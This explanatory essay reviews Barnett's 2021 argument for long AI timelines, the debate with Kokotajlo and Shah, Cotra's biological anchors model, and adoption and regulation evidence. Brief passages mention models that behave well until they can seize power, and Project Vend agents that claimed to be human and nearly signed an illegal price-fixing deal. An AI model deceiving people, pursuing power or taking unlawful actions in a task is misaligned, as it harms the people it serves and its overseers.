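# Matthew Barnett's "Three reasons to expect long AI timelines" (2021)

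## What Barnett claimed, and whether his conclusion follows

"Three reasons to expect long AI timelines" is an essay that Matthew Barnett posted in April 2021 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or impact. Barnett thought forecasters were leaving out three sources of delay, and he concluded that transformative AI was unlikely within about 50 years. His main critic in the comments was Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

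Barnett's first reason was deployment lag, the time between a technology's first working version and its wide effect on the economy, which has lasted decades for most technologies. His second was that people in 2021 were, he thought, overrating the generality of AI systems, much as researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had expected too much to follow from computer chess. Generality here means how far a system's ability carries over to tasks unlike those it was built for. His third was regulation, which he expected to slow AI as it had slowed nuclear power.

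Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters often define it by a rate of economic growth instead. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Barnett took as his reference point, used the term for AI that makes gross world product, the combined output of all countries, grow by 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Barnett has used a threshold of 30%. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, is a different milestone because it is defined by a system's abilities rather than its effect on the economy.

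### The forecast Barnett started from

Much of the debate in early 2021 was about a long draft report that Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had circulated in 2020. Rohin Shah, editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, adopted her model with a few changes and got a median of about 2055, meaning he thought transformative AI had an even chance of arriving by then. Before 2020, Barnett had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) called the report the most useful he had seen but said it should not narrow that range by much.

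A month before Barnett's essay, Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) tried to isolate what forecasters disagreed about. Kokotajlo asked readers how likely transformative AI would be if the ideas of 2020 could run on computers a trillion times faster. Someone who answers "very likely" believes computing power is the main thing missing. Kokotajlo himself favored that view.

Cotra's biological anchors method builds on the same belief. She assumed that a machine learning model using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative once trained. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described her as asking how much it would cost to train a model as big as a brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when that would be cheap enough for someone to try.

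Cotra worked mostly on estimating how much computation training would take with 2020's algorithms. Her median estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second. She raised this tenfold to allow for the difference between brains and the machine learning models of 2020. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. From trends in existing language models, she estimated that it would need around 10¹³ training examples. The total also depends on the length of each example, which she called the horizon. If the model's output can be scored after one second of activity, as in predicting the next word of a text, training takes about 10³⁰ FLOP. If the model must act for an hour before it can be scored, training takes 3,600 times as much.

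Cotra did not know which horizon would matter, so she divided the possibilities into three ranges. She added three anchors that bypass the brain-sized model or change its size, and weighted each by the chance that it describes the route that needs the least compute.

| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a human brain performs in 32 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP, adjusted upward | 5% |
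| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 to 1,000 seconds per example | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 1,000 to 1 million seconds per example | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 million to 1 billion seconds per example | 15% |
| Genome | Model with as many parameters as the human genome has units of information, and long examples | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
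| None of these | | 10% |

The combined distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. The blogger Scott Alexander put its median at 10³⁵ FLOP in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

Cotra used three further estimates to turn this quantity into a date. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years before leveling off. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a maximum total reduction of between tenfold and 100,000-fold. She also expected the most anyone would spend on a single training run to reach about $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's annual output. If R is the computation required with 2020 algorithms, A is the factor by which algorithms have improved by year Y, F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys in that year, and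 S is the most dollars anyone will spend on the run, then the probability that the training run is affordable by year Y is the probability that R ÷ A is no greater than F × S.

Alexander summarized the result in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, as a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra then considered what the model omits. Progress could be slower if training data runs short, systems prove unreliable or regulation stalls research. It could be faster if developers find a cheaper method, or build something that transforms the economy without matching people at everything. She guessed that these factors roughly cancel, rounded the median to 2050, and named 2040 and 2080 as the earliest and latest medians she found plausible.

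### From three reasons to 50 years

Barnett found it "a bit difficult to see" how transformative AI would come in the next 50 years. He added that even on some of Cotra's more optimistic assumptions, his three effects would "add a few decades". He started from an existing forecast and added the delays he thought its author had left out, instead of building a rival model.

Kokotajlo's short reply mostly disputed the size of that addition. He argued that the three reasons prove too much, because one could apply them to self-driving cars, 3D printing, reusable rockets, smartphones or virtual reality headsets, and nobody would forecast 50 years for each of those. He saw nothing in the reasons that produces the number 50. He also pointed out that someone could have made the same case in 1981. It would then have ruled out transformative AI until about 2031, ten years after Barnett's post.

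That last objection defeats Barnett's argument only if the three reasons are supposed to yield a date by themselves. They would then yield a different date each year someone stated them, and the dates would contradict one another. But if the reasons are corrections to Cotra's forecast, her forecast supplies the date, and a writer in 1981 would have been correcting some other forecast. Barnett's reference to her report favors this second reading, which leaves the argument's form intact but makes its conclusion depend entirely on how many years the corrections add.

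Kokotajlo also complained that Barnett had listed only reasons to expect later dates. Barnett replied that his argument assumed, without saying so, that current forecasts neglected these three points. He had left out the outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, because plenty of people had already made that argument. (Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, working almost entirely from the outside view, had put the chance of AGI by 2100 at between 5% and 35%.) Barnett compared himself to someone arguing for a scientific theory, who presents evidence for one side and leaves the rest to others.

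This is a reasonable account of what an essay may do, and Kokotajlo accepted part of it. In a second comment he agreed that forecasts should allow for all three phenomena and that Cotra had said little about them. He thought they should add about five years to whatever timeline one held before. He also said he could name a long list of neglected considerations on the other side, though he did not give the list there, and he proposed a call to compare their overall views. His first comment had promised a fuller response, but he posted only these two comments in the exchange.

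Barnett's premise that these reasons were neglected holds better for some than for others. Cotra mentioned that regulation could stall research but did not estimate its effect separately. Shah argued that Cotra had also dealt with generality, because her estimate of the training requirement already accounts for how large a model must be to do general work. Deployment lag is the clearest omission, since her calculation stops when somebody can afford the training run.

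Whether the conclusion follows is then partly a matter of arithmetic. Fifty years from April 2021 is 2071.

| Starting median | Plus 5 years | Plus 20 years | Plus 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 (Cotra's earliest plausible) | 2045 | 2060 | 2070 |
| 2050 (Cotra's best guess) | 2055 | 2070 | 2080 |
| 2080 (Cotra's latest plausible) | 2085 | 2100 | 2110 |

Adding Kokotajlo's five-year delay to Cotra's best guess gives 2055, well inside Barnett's window. Adding "a few decades" gives a date at the edge of the window or just past it. If the starting date is 2040, even a 30-year delay gives only 2070, which makes the remark about her more optimistic assumptions hard to defend. If it is 2080, the median is already past 2071 without any delay.

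Using medians also makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. A median later than 2071 means only that the chance of transformative AI by then is below one half. If Cotra's whole distribution moves 25 years later, the chance by 2071 becomes the chance she originally gave for 2046, which is near 40% on a straight line between her figures for 2031 and 2052. If the distribution moves only five years, the same rough method gives about 60%. The two men's disagreement over the size of the delay therefore changes the chance by about 20 percentage points, and even a 40% chance is too high to fit the claim that transformative AI by 2071 is difficult to see. The delay would have to be 40 years to bring the chance by 2071 down to 10%.

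Shah's and Kokotajlo's figures were judgments, and Barnett gave no breakdown of his "few decades". Shah independently said that deployment lag and regulation led him to move the biological anchors estimate about five years later, and noted that the estimate already included some allowance for such delays. In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), Barnett said he had been imagining a 20-year delay from regulation and now thought 3 to 10 years more reasonable. A 20-year delay would account for most of his original claim, but a delay of 3 to 10 years would move 2050 only to between 2053 and 2060, before any allowance for deployment lag.

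For Barnett's argument about generality, we can use Cotra's own rates of progress to convert years into computing power. If prices halve every 2.5 years, a given budget buys ten times as much computation after about eight years, and algorithms improving at a similar pace shorten that to about four. For overestimated generality to add 25 years to the timeline by itself, Cotra would have to have underestimated the training requirement by a factor of between a thousand and a million. Her distribution is wide enough to allow such an error, but Barnett gave no reason to expect one that large.

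A year later, Karnofsky made much the same complaint as Kokotajlo. Barnett had cited the essay as a specific argument for expecting transformative AI after 2100. Karnofsky replied in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, on his blog Cold Takes, that it offered only reasons why AI might take longer if all else were equal, with no model weighing them against anything. Barnett answered that he did not need a model to make a point, and that someone could easily use his arguments to build one that put more probability on late dates. He conceded that until someone did, the size of the effect was uncertain, so the three reasons alone do not support the 50-year figure.

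Barnett made a stronger case for long timelines in his 2022 comment on Cotra's report. He pointed out that the price of computing had recently been halving about every 3.5 years, slower than she assumed, and he thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. He also objected that she had used single estimates for prices, algorithms and spending, so the final distribution left out her uncertainty about them. One reader noted that including this uncertainty would make very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. The hardware criticism supports only later dates. In reply to it, Karnofsky cited a version of Cotra's calculation that used the 3.5-year rate, a low ceiling on hardware progress and several other cautious assumptions, and gave a median of about 2100. He considered that combination too conservative, but a reader who accepted it would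 have stronger grounds for Barnett's conclusion than his April 2021 essay gave.

### The date of invention and the date of impact

Shah defended Barnett's use of deployment lag and regulation against the possible objection that the date worth forecasting is when somebody first builds the technology. He argued that people can influence how AI turns out until it has wide effects, so the date of those effects is the relevant one for someone deciding what to do. If developers built transformative AI in 2050 and it took 20 years to spread, lawmakers and safety researchers would have those 20 years to work with the finished technology.

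Shah made an exception for an AI system that improves itself so fast that it achieves its goals soon after someone builds it, though he did not find the arguments for that scenario obvious. But the date of impact can mislead even without such fast self-improvement, because a system may become dangerous before most of the economy uses it. Barnett wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that AI could be highly competent, general and dangerous well before it could push world growth above 30% a year. A commenter there argued that rules that keep AI out of jobs delay its economic effects but do little to delay a catastrophe. Barnett replied that taxes or limits on AI chips would delay both.

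Stronger AI systems may also overtake the first generation while it is still spreading. Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, gives even odds that less than four years will separate AI able to do 90% of knowledge work from AI plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He expects the earlier kind to take longer than that to spread through the economy. If he is right, then by the date forecast for human-level AI to have changed most workplaces, stronger AI will already have begun to change the world.

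Like Shah, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* starts from what someone making plans needs, and it dates transformative AI by the point before which those plans should produce results. Two of its examples of that point are effects on society: AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. The third is the ability to take over from humanity if the AI were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Someone preparing for mass unemployment can add all of Barnett's deployment lag to Cotra's date, but someone trying to make an AI with that ability safe before it exists should add none of it.

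## Whether slow adoption and regulation delay AI's effects

### Why technologies take decades to spread

Barnett illustrated deployment lag with a graph of how long earlier inventions had taken to spread. The electrification of factories shows why adoption can take so long. Roots of Progress, in *big tech transitions are slow*, explains that factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for one large electric motor. To benefit from electricity, they had to redesign their equipment so that each machine had its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials instead of along a central power shaft. Transitions of this kind took decades or centuries, counting from the first practical invention until the older technology was obsolete. That endpoint is later than the one relevant to Barnett's argument, because electricity changed the economy well before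 steam engines became obsolete.

Several commenters thought AI would spread faster. One pointed out that adoption has sped up over time, and another noted that the curves for recent products on Barnett's own graph were steeper. Developers can also send software over the internet in moments, whereas cars and refrigerators have to be made in factories.

Another commenter argued that the comparison with earlier technologies doesn't apply to AGI at all. People have to know how to use an ordinary technology and decide to use it. Neither would be necessary for an AI that could do nearly every part of a job better and more cheaply than a person. It could find work in existing roles within weeks, as a highly skilled immigrant does. It could also start companies and invest the profits, so nobody else would have to choose to adopt it.

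This objection applies only to AI that can do whole jobs. Someone asked whether slightly less able systems would come first, and was told that this would weaken Barnett's case. Employers would have spent years adapting to the weaker systems, so part of the lag would already be over when the stronger ones arrived.

In a later discussion of the same comparison, a skeptic doubted that most immigrants integrate so fast. A newcomer can find odd jobs within weeks, but very few arrive and take charge of an important desk at a large bank. Employers want a record of good work before they give someone such responsibility, and a new AI system would not have one either.

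Trust matters less when the buyer can check the work at a glance. A website owner in that discussion had been negotiating with artists over ornamental capital letters for his site, but he ended the talks the night image generators became good enough. He distinguished between AI that helps workers, which people may take decades to learn to use well, and AI that replaces them, which employers can adopt immediately.

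### How much work AI could take over without new equipment

One commenter responded to the point about software by arguing that most economically important uses of AGI, such as driving cars or replacing fast-food workers, need physical equipment. His opponent suggested looking at the jobs people already do from home. The first commenter then cited figures showing that Americans worked remotely for an average of 5.8 days a month in 2020, up from 2.4 before, which is 29% of about 20 monthly working days. He concluded that if AI took over all of this work within a year, productivity would rise by 29%, just above the 25% annual growth he used to define transformative AI.

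Whether output rises by 29% depends on what the replaced workers do next. Suppose every day of work is equally valuable and total output starts at 100.

| Situation | On-site work | Remote work | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 71 | 29 | 100 |
| AI does the remote work and the freed workers stay idle | 71 | 29 | 100 |
| Freed workers move to on-site jobs and AI does the same remote work as before | 100 | 29 | 129 |
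| Freed workers move to on-site jobs and AI expands remote work in proportion | 100 | 41 | 141 |

If the freed workers stay idle, the economy doesn't grow, though output per hour of human work rises by 41% because 71 hours now produce what 100 did. If they move to on-site jobs and are equally productive there, the economy grows by 29%, as the commenter says. For it to grow by 41%, AI must also do more remote work than people did before, so that the balance between remote and on-site work stays the same. Both growth figures assume that employers have enough vehicles, tools and workplaces for the extra on-site staff.

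The gain also happens only once. If employers took ten years to make the change, a 29% increase would add about 2.6 percentage points to annual growth, and a 41% increase about 3.5. Neither is close to the rates that define transformative AI. So under a definition based on growth, whether this much automation counts as transformative can depend on how long deployment takes.

The 29% could be too high or too low. The commenter noted that much of the telework was at-home learning and that AI might not be able to do all of it. He also expected much of the rest to be automated before AGI. His opponent argued that very cheap labor would create jobs that nobody pays for today, and that AGI would make existing robots more useful. The first commenter doubted the point about robots, saying that neither a robot vacuum cleaner nor a car-factory robot would gain much from extra intelligence. But if AI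 can do far more remote work than people did, and that work is valuable without more on-site labor, 41% is no longer the upper limit.

### What adoption has looked like since

Surveys so far mostly measure AI that helps with parts of a job, so they are only indirect evidence of how fast AI that could fully replace a worker would spread. Jeffrey Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys from late 2025.

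| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers using generative AI for work daily | 12% |
| Workforce employed at firms that use AI, according to executives | 78% |

Allen attributes much of the gap between 18% and 78% to firm size. Most firms are small, but large firms employ most workers and use AI more. The Census Bureau, which produced the 18% figure, has since published an employment-weighted version in the working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Weighting raises the share to only 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points. The rest may come from how the surveys choose firms and word their questions, or from pressure on executives to report that they use AI. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work.

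Most of the apparent jump in firms' AI use in late 2025 came from a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. Just under 10% of firms reported using AI in September, when the bureau asked only about its use in producing goods or services. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure reached 18% by December. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% under the broader wording from December to early May. TechInformed, reporting on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the figure for the second quarter of 2026 at just over 21%.

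That is a rise of roughly seven percentage points a year. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by about 2030, less than eight years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Adoption often speeds up partway through, so the date could be earlier. Either way, adoption is faster than the electrification of factories and much slower than an immigrant finding a job. Businesses' forecasts have been close lately. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months. Two years earlier, they expected the share to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by only 14%.

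Individuals took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. About 40% of American adults were using it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for the PC after three years and about 20% for the internet after two. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to this comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the fullest recent case for slow diffusion. They note that PCs were expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, and that most people used generative AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024. The corresponding gain in labor productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, assuming that AI makes an hour of work 25% more productive.

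*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, calls such choices of measure "somewhat twisted". Hours of use are a sensible starting point for estimating output, which is what Cotra's definition of transformative AI refers to, though they are a poor guide to importance, since one short chatbot answer can settle a large decision. Use was still light in November 2025. Of the executives in Allen's third survey, 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and another 29% for one to five hours.

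The figures by industry partly support the commenter who stressed physical equipment. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that, nationally, information, professional services, education and finance are well ahead of agriculture, transportation and construction in AI use. But of the five large industries Allen examined, workers' use of generative AI grew fastest in manufacturing, rising 14.5 percentage points in a year. Manufacturers employ many office workers, so this doesn't necessarily mean that AI has reached the production line.

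### Regulation, competition and the nuclear example

When a reader asked which of his three reasons mattered most, Barnett said he was least certain about regulation. He thought progress might be so fast and widely celebrated that people would not want to stop it.

One commenter argued that governments would have no real choice but to allow AI adoption. A country with AI that can drive could stop paying several million drivers. Firms that were slow to adopt AI would lose to cheaper competitors, and countries that were slow would fall behind their rivals. Someone replied that this reasoning would rule out the overregulation that already exists in other industries. They argued that competition puts pressure on companies, but the regulators who oversee those companies don't bear the losses caused by delay.

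The two then argued about Barnett's own example, nuclear power. The one who thought regulation could delay AI's effects said that suitable rules could make nuclear energy ten times cheaper than existing sources, but that no country had adopted them. His opponent replied that electricity from old reactors whose construction had been paid off cost $29 per megawatt-hour, compared with $31 for the cheapest solar power and $28 for power from paid-off gas plants. He concluded that even a reactor that cost nothing to build would not produce electricity at a tenth of the going price.

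His figures make a tenfold saving hard to believe, but they do not show that regulation was harmless. Safety rules affect staffing and maintenance as well as construction, so the $29 already includes some of their cost. Barnett referred him to a book review linked in the original essay, about a book that attributes most of the expense to regulation. Barnett thought, based on its chart of past construction costs, that relatively safe nuclear power could be available for a fraction of its current price. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* quotes the futurist Herman Kahn's complaint that America's environmental review law had held up pipelines, refineries and geothermal plants as well as nuclear ones.

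China was a test of whether competition overrides caution. It had serious coal pollution and strong reasons to want cheap reactors, but at the time of the exchange the commenters believed it had started no new plants since late 2016. One took this as evidence that reactors are uneconomical. Another blamed public fear after the 2011 Fukushima accident, citing a Chinese government survey in which only 40% of people supported nuclear power. China has since resumed building reactors in large numbers.

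Governments may find research harder to control than products. The commenter who compared AGI to an immigrant expected its development to consist mostly of writing and testing code inside research departments. He argued that politicians get angry about the algorithms a company uses on the public but pay little attention to what it tests internally. He also saw no precedent for regulating open-source tools and academic papers. Another commenter joked that researchers would respond to a ban by calling their work "maths". But training a large model takes many specialized chips, which governments can restrict more easily than ideas.

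### Cases where rules did and did not slow AI

Governments have slowed particular products. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after making changes to satisfy the regulator. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The suspension did lasting damage to Cruise, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year, but its rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

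The clearest test of whether regulation delays AI development is the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models. Gans (2024), an economist, wrote that his field usually worries about new technology spreading too slowly, whereas the letter's signatories thought AI was spreading too fast. He noted that rules slowing a technology were nothing new, and cited stem-cell research and human cloning as cases where ethical concerns had arisen. No government ordered the pause, and the laboratories went on training larger models. The United States did begin restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. These restrictions contradict one commenter's assumption that most countries could buy as many chips as they wanted, but they slow China and leave American developers free to continue.

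Narayanan and Kapoor see a longer delay in medicine and criminal justice. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They give safety as a major reason for the delay and say that regulators often enforce safety, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk systems.

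This evidence does not separate the effects of regulation from those of poor performance. One example is medical software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital would have good reason to reject it even if no law required it to.

Barnett made a related point in a 2023 comment under his own essay. People have long experience of how reliable other people are and very little of how reliable AI will be, so he expected them to demand a long record of excellent results before trusting it with anything dangerous. He cited regulators' skepticism about Tesla's Autopilot, which he thought did what people wanted in perhaps more than 99% of situations. By then he had moved from long timelines to medium ones, mainly because of rapid recent progress and his thinking on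 other questions, but he still considered regulation underrated. Cases since then support his view for products that can injure people, but they provide little evidence of the general delay to AI development that his forecast depended on.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

This was still disputed in 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment named the pace of AI progress and the importance of barriers to adoption as one of two core disagreements about AI and jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in more detail than Barnett did that barriers will slow AI's effects. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their assumptions, observes that before ChatGPT most people would have considered that pace quite fast.

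In a slide presentation, Narayanan divides the process into inventing methods, developing products, and diffusion, which begins with early adopters and ends with organizations adapting to the technology. Each stage has its own obstacles. Researchers concentrate on the same ideas. A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to be sold as a product. Users then have to learn the product, and employers and lawmakers have to change how they work. Because most of these obstacles come after invention, Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

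Self-driving cars are their main example of a product that was slow to develop. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems through repeated practice, but each round meant driving in more realistic conditions, and safety limited how much more realistic each round could be than the last. The process took more than two decades.

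An organization can adopt AI heavily without replacing workers. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It also employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. But AI's effects can be hard to foresee even when it spreads slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers.

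The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, but that the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis predictor, while its doctors can open a chatbot right away. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is still doing the doctor's job, so these figures are better evidence of how fast people adopt a helpful tool than of how fast employers will replace workers.

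The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It concludes that self-driving cars have taken two decades because current AI needs so much data, which could change, and not because of a fixed limit on learning. This makes self-driving cars a weaker basis for forecasting later systems, although developers would still have to convince regulators that a car that learned quickly was safe.

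The AI Futures Project's main argument is that a much smaller set of users will matter most, namely AI companies, governments and armed forces. It puts AI companies first because they can use their models to speed up AI research. They face little regulation and already use their latest models internally, so neither regulation nor slow adoption would delay them much. The group expects this to produce a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. It accepts that factories will be harder to change, but thinks that far more capable AI could help to design the robots and persuade officials to cut red tape. The adoption rates of the 2020s, which suggest a lag of years or decades, are the best guide available if AI stays at the level of a useful assistant, but a poor one if the group is right.

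## Whether AI is less general than it looks

Whether AI stays a useful assistant or comes to do whole jobs depends largely on its generality, the subject of Barnett's second reason. His argument has five steps:

1. AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected that a program that mastered chess would open the way to many other tasks.
2. Programs did master chess, and the other tasks remained unsolved.
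3. People in 2021 were drawing similarly broad conclusions from the success of language models.
4. Larger models will be more capable and more general, but Barnett could see no way to make a descendant of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, manage a corporation.
5. Forecasts that expect transformative AI to come from larger models are therefore too early.

The essay's account of the history is sound. New Savanna (2022), a blog, quotes researcher Luke Muehlhauser's survey of old AI forecasts. One of his examples is John McCarthy, who reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Muehlhauser suggests that such optimism came partly from the idea that solving chess might be roughly equivalent to solving AI as a whole. New Savanna considers chess a poor test because it is very specialized and unlike most human thought.

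Chess appealed to researchers because it has clear rules and a goal that is easy to check. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who described in 1950 how to program a computer to play chess, thought the game had little practical importance. He hoped similar methods would solve other problems, including translation between languages. A classic chess program lists the legal moves, the replies to each, and so on for several turns. It then scores the resulting positions and picks the move that leads to the best one it can force. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion this way in 1997, searching about 200 million positions a second. The method does not work for translation, because no rulebook lists the possible translations of a sentence or gives a formula for scoring them.

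### Why language models may differ from chess programs

One commenter objected that chess programs were built to win at chess, while self-supervised learning is meant to produce abilities that developers can reuse. In self-supervised learning, the training procedure hides part of the data and adjusts the model until it predicts the missing part well. For GPT-3, the hidden part was the next word of a text. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label examples, and the model can learn from much of the internet. To predict text on every subject, the model has to form internal representations of grammar, facts and style. Developers can then feed these representations into a model as simple as a linear regression to solve a new task. GPT-3 could also do some new tasks, including translation into English, when its instructions included a few examples.

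This badly weakens the comparison with chess, but it doesn't show that a language model could run a company. Another commenter ranked tasks by how easily a computer can simulate them and score the result. Games are easy on both counts. Driving is harder, because a car can reach its destination but suffer more damage than the trip was worth. Most of a manager's work involves people. The commenter ranked such work last, because nobody can simulate a person the way engineers simulate solid objects, and he declined to predict when AI would master it.

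Shah objected that Barnett's reasoning, applied to evolution, would imply that humans cannot manage corporations either. Our ancestors had no corporations, yet people run them, and he asked why GPT models could not likewise do things they were not trained to do. The example shows that an ability can appear without training for it, but not how much training a language model would need. Evolution did at least select for living in groups and dealing with rivals, which is closer to management than predicting text is.

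Barnett's remark that he could not see a way, however hard he tried, is also weak evidence about the next 50 years. One commenter noted that forecasters tend to fail to account for techniques they don't know about, a bias that makes timelines too long. He thought the argument risked becoming a contest in naming biases.

Shah expected Barnett to say that at some scale models might learn to manage companies, but that this scale could be far off. He replied in advance that the biological anchors framework already estimates what scale would be enough. Barnett answered that one could say the same to Shannon if Shannon had claimed that some amount of brute-force search would solve translation. Estimating how much computing power is needed doesn't help if adding computing power is the wrong approach.

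That is a fair point about Cotra's method, which has to assume that training a large enough model will work. But translation is an awkward example for Barnett. It did need a different method from chess, but the one that worked was training neural networks on large collections of text, the method whose generality he was questioning. By 2021 this had made machine translation good enough for everyday use, and Google researchers first presented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, as a translation system.

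### Doing a chief executive's job and being trusted with it

Barnett also replied to Shah that making a model manage a corporation takes more than giving it enough general intelligence to do so in principle, because developers must also get it to do what they want. Shah thought it would be hard to make models that really do what people want, rather than models that only seem to or that behave well until they can seize power. But he did not expect it to be hard to make a model appear to do roughly the right thing. Developers could write better instructions, or have people compare the model's outputs and train it towards the ones they prefer. Shah had once worried that Cotra left out the cost of this human feedback, but he roughly calculated that computing would cost far more.

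Barnett returned to the discussion in his 2023 comment about how slowly people would come to trust AI. He argued that large companies would not appoint a language model as chief executive just because it acted like one. Shah replied that Barnett had conflated whether an AI can do a chief executive's job as well as a person with whether people believe it can. Shah counted an AI as doing the job even if it would later turn on its owners, provided it performed well until then. He agreed that belief could lag far behind ability, but he had understood the original essay to be about ability, and he disagreed with Barnett on that.

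By then Barnett did not disagree much either. He thought AI could do something very similar to a chief executive's work within "maybe five years", or by about 2028. He said he had meant the second reason to cover the whole difficulty of getting AI to do highly skilled work reliably, including making it pursue the right goals. Shah said the essay had seemed to make a quite different argument, and Barnett said Shah had not misread it. Barnett no longer agreed with some of what he had written about generality. He said he would probably rewrite that part completely, and apologized if he had played down how poor some of its points were.

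The revised argument is more plausible, but it overlaps with the argument about deployment lag. Suppose an AI system can run a company in 2030, but firms don't trust it to do so until 2035. A forecaster can count those five years as time spent finishing the technology or as slow adoption. Counting them as both would add ten years to the forecast for a five-year delay.

### Shops and businesses run by AI

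Developers did find a way to put language models in charge of a business, by connecting the model to software that carries out its instructions. This arrangement is known as an agent. The model reads a description of the situation and writes the next action, such as emailing a supplier or changing a price. The software takes that action and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one of the earliest such trials, a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. The first manager, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. It sold tungsten cubes well below cost and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic then switched to newer models and gave the agent a web browser, customer records and access to what it had paid for each item. After that, the business rarely had a losing week, even as it added machines in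 New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Anthropic also tested an AI in the job Barnett had in mind, on a tiny scale, by appointing a second agent as the shop's chief executive. It set sales targets, and discounts fell by about 80%. But it approved requests to treat customers leniently eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The chief executive and the shopkeeper sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, which had the same blind spots as the shopkeeper because both ran on the same model.

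Staff who set out to fool the agents often succeeded. The agents nearly signed a contract to fix the future price of onions, which American law has banned since 1958. The shopkeeper offered an employee a job as a security guard at less than the minimum wage and declared another employee chief executive after a dubious vote. When Wall Street Journal reporters took over the testing, they talked their machine into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). People had to stack the shelves as well as rescue the agents from bad deals, but only the rescues bear on whether AI can manage.

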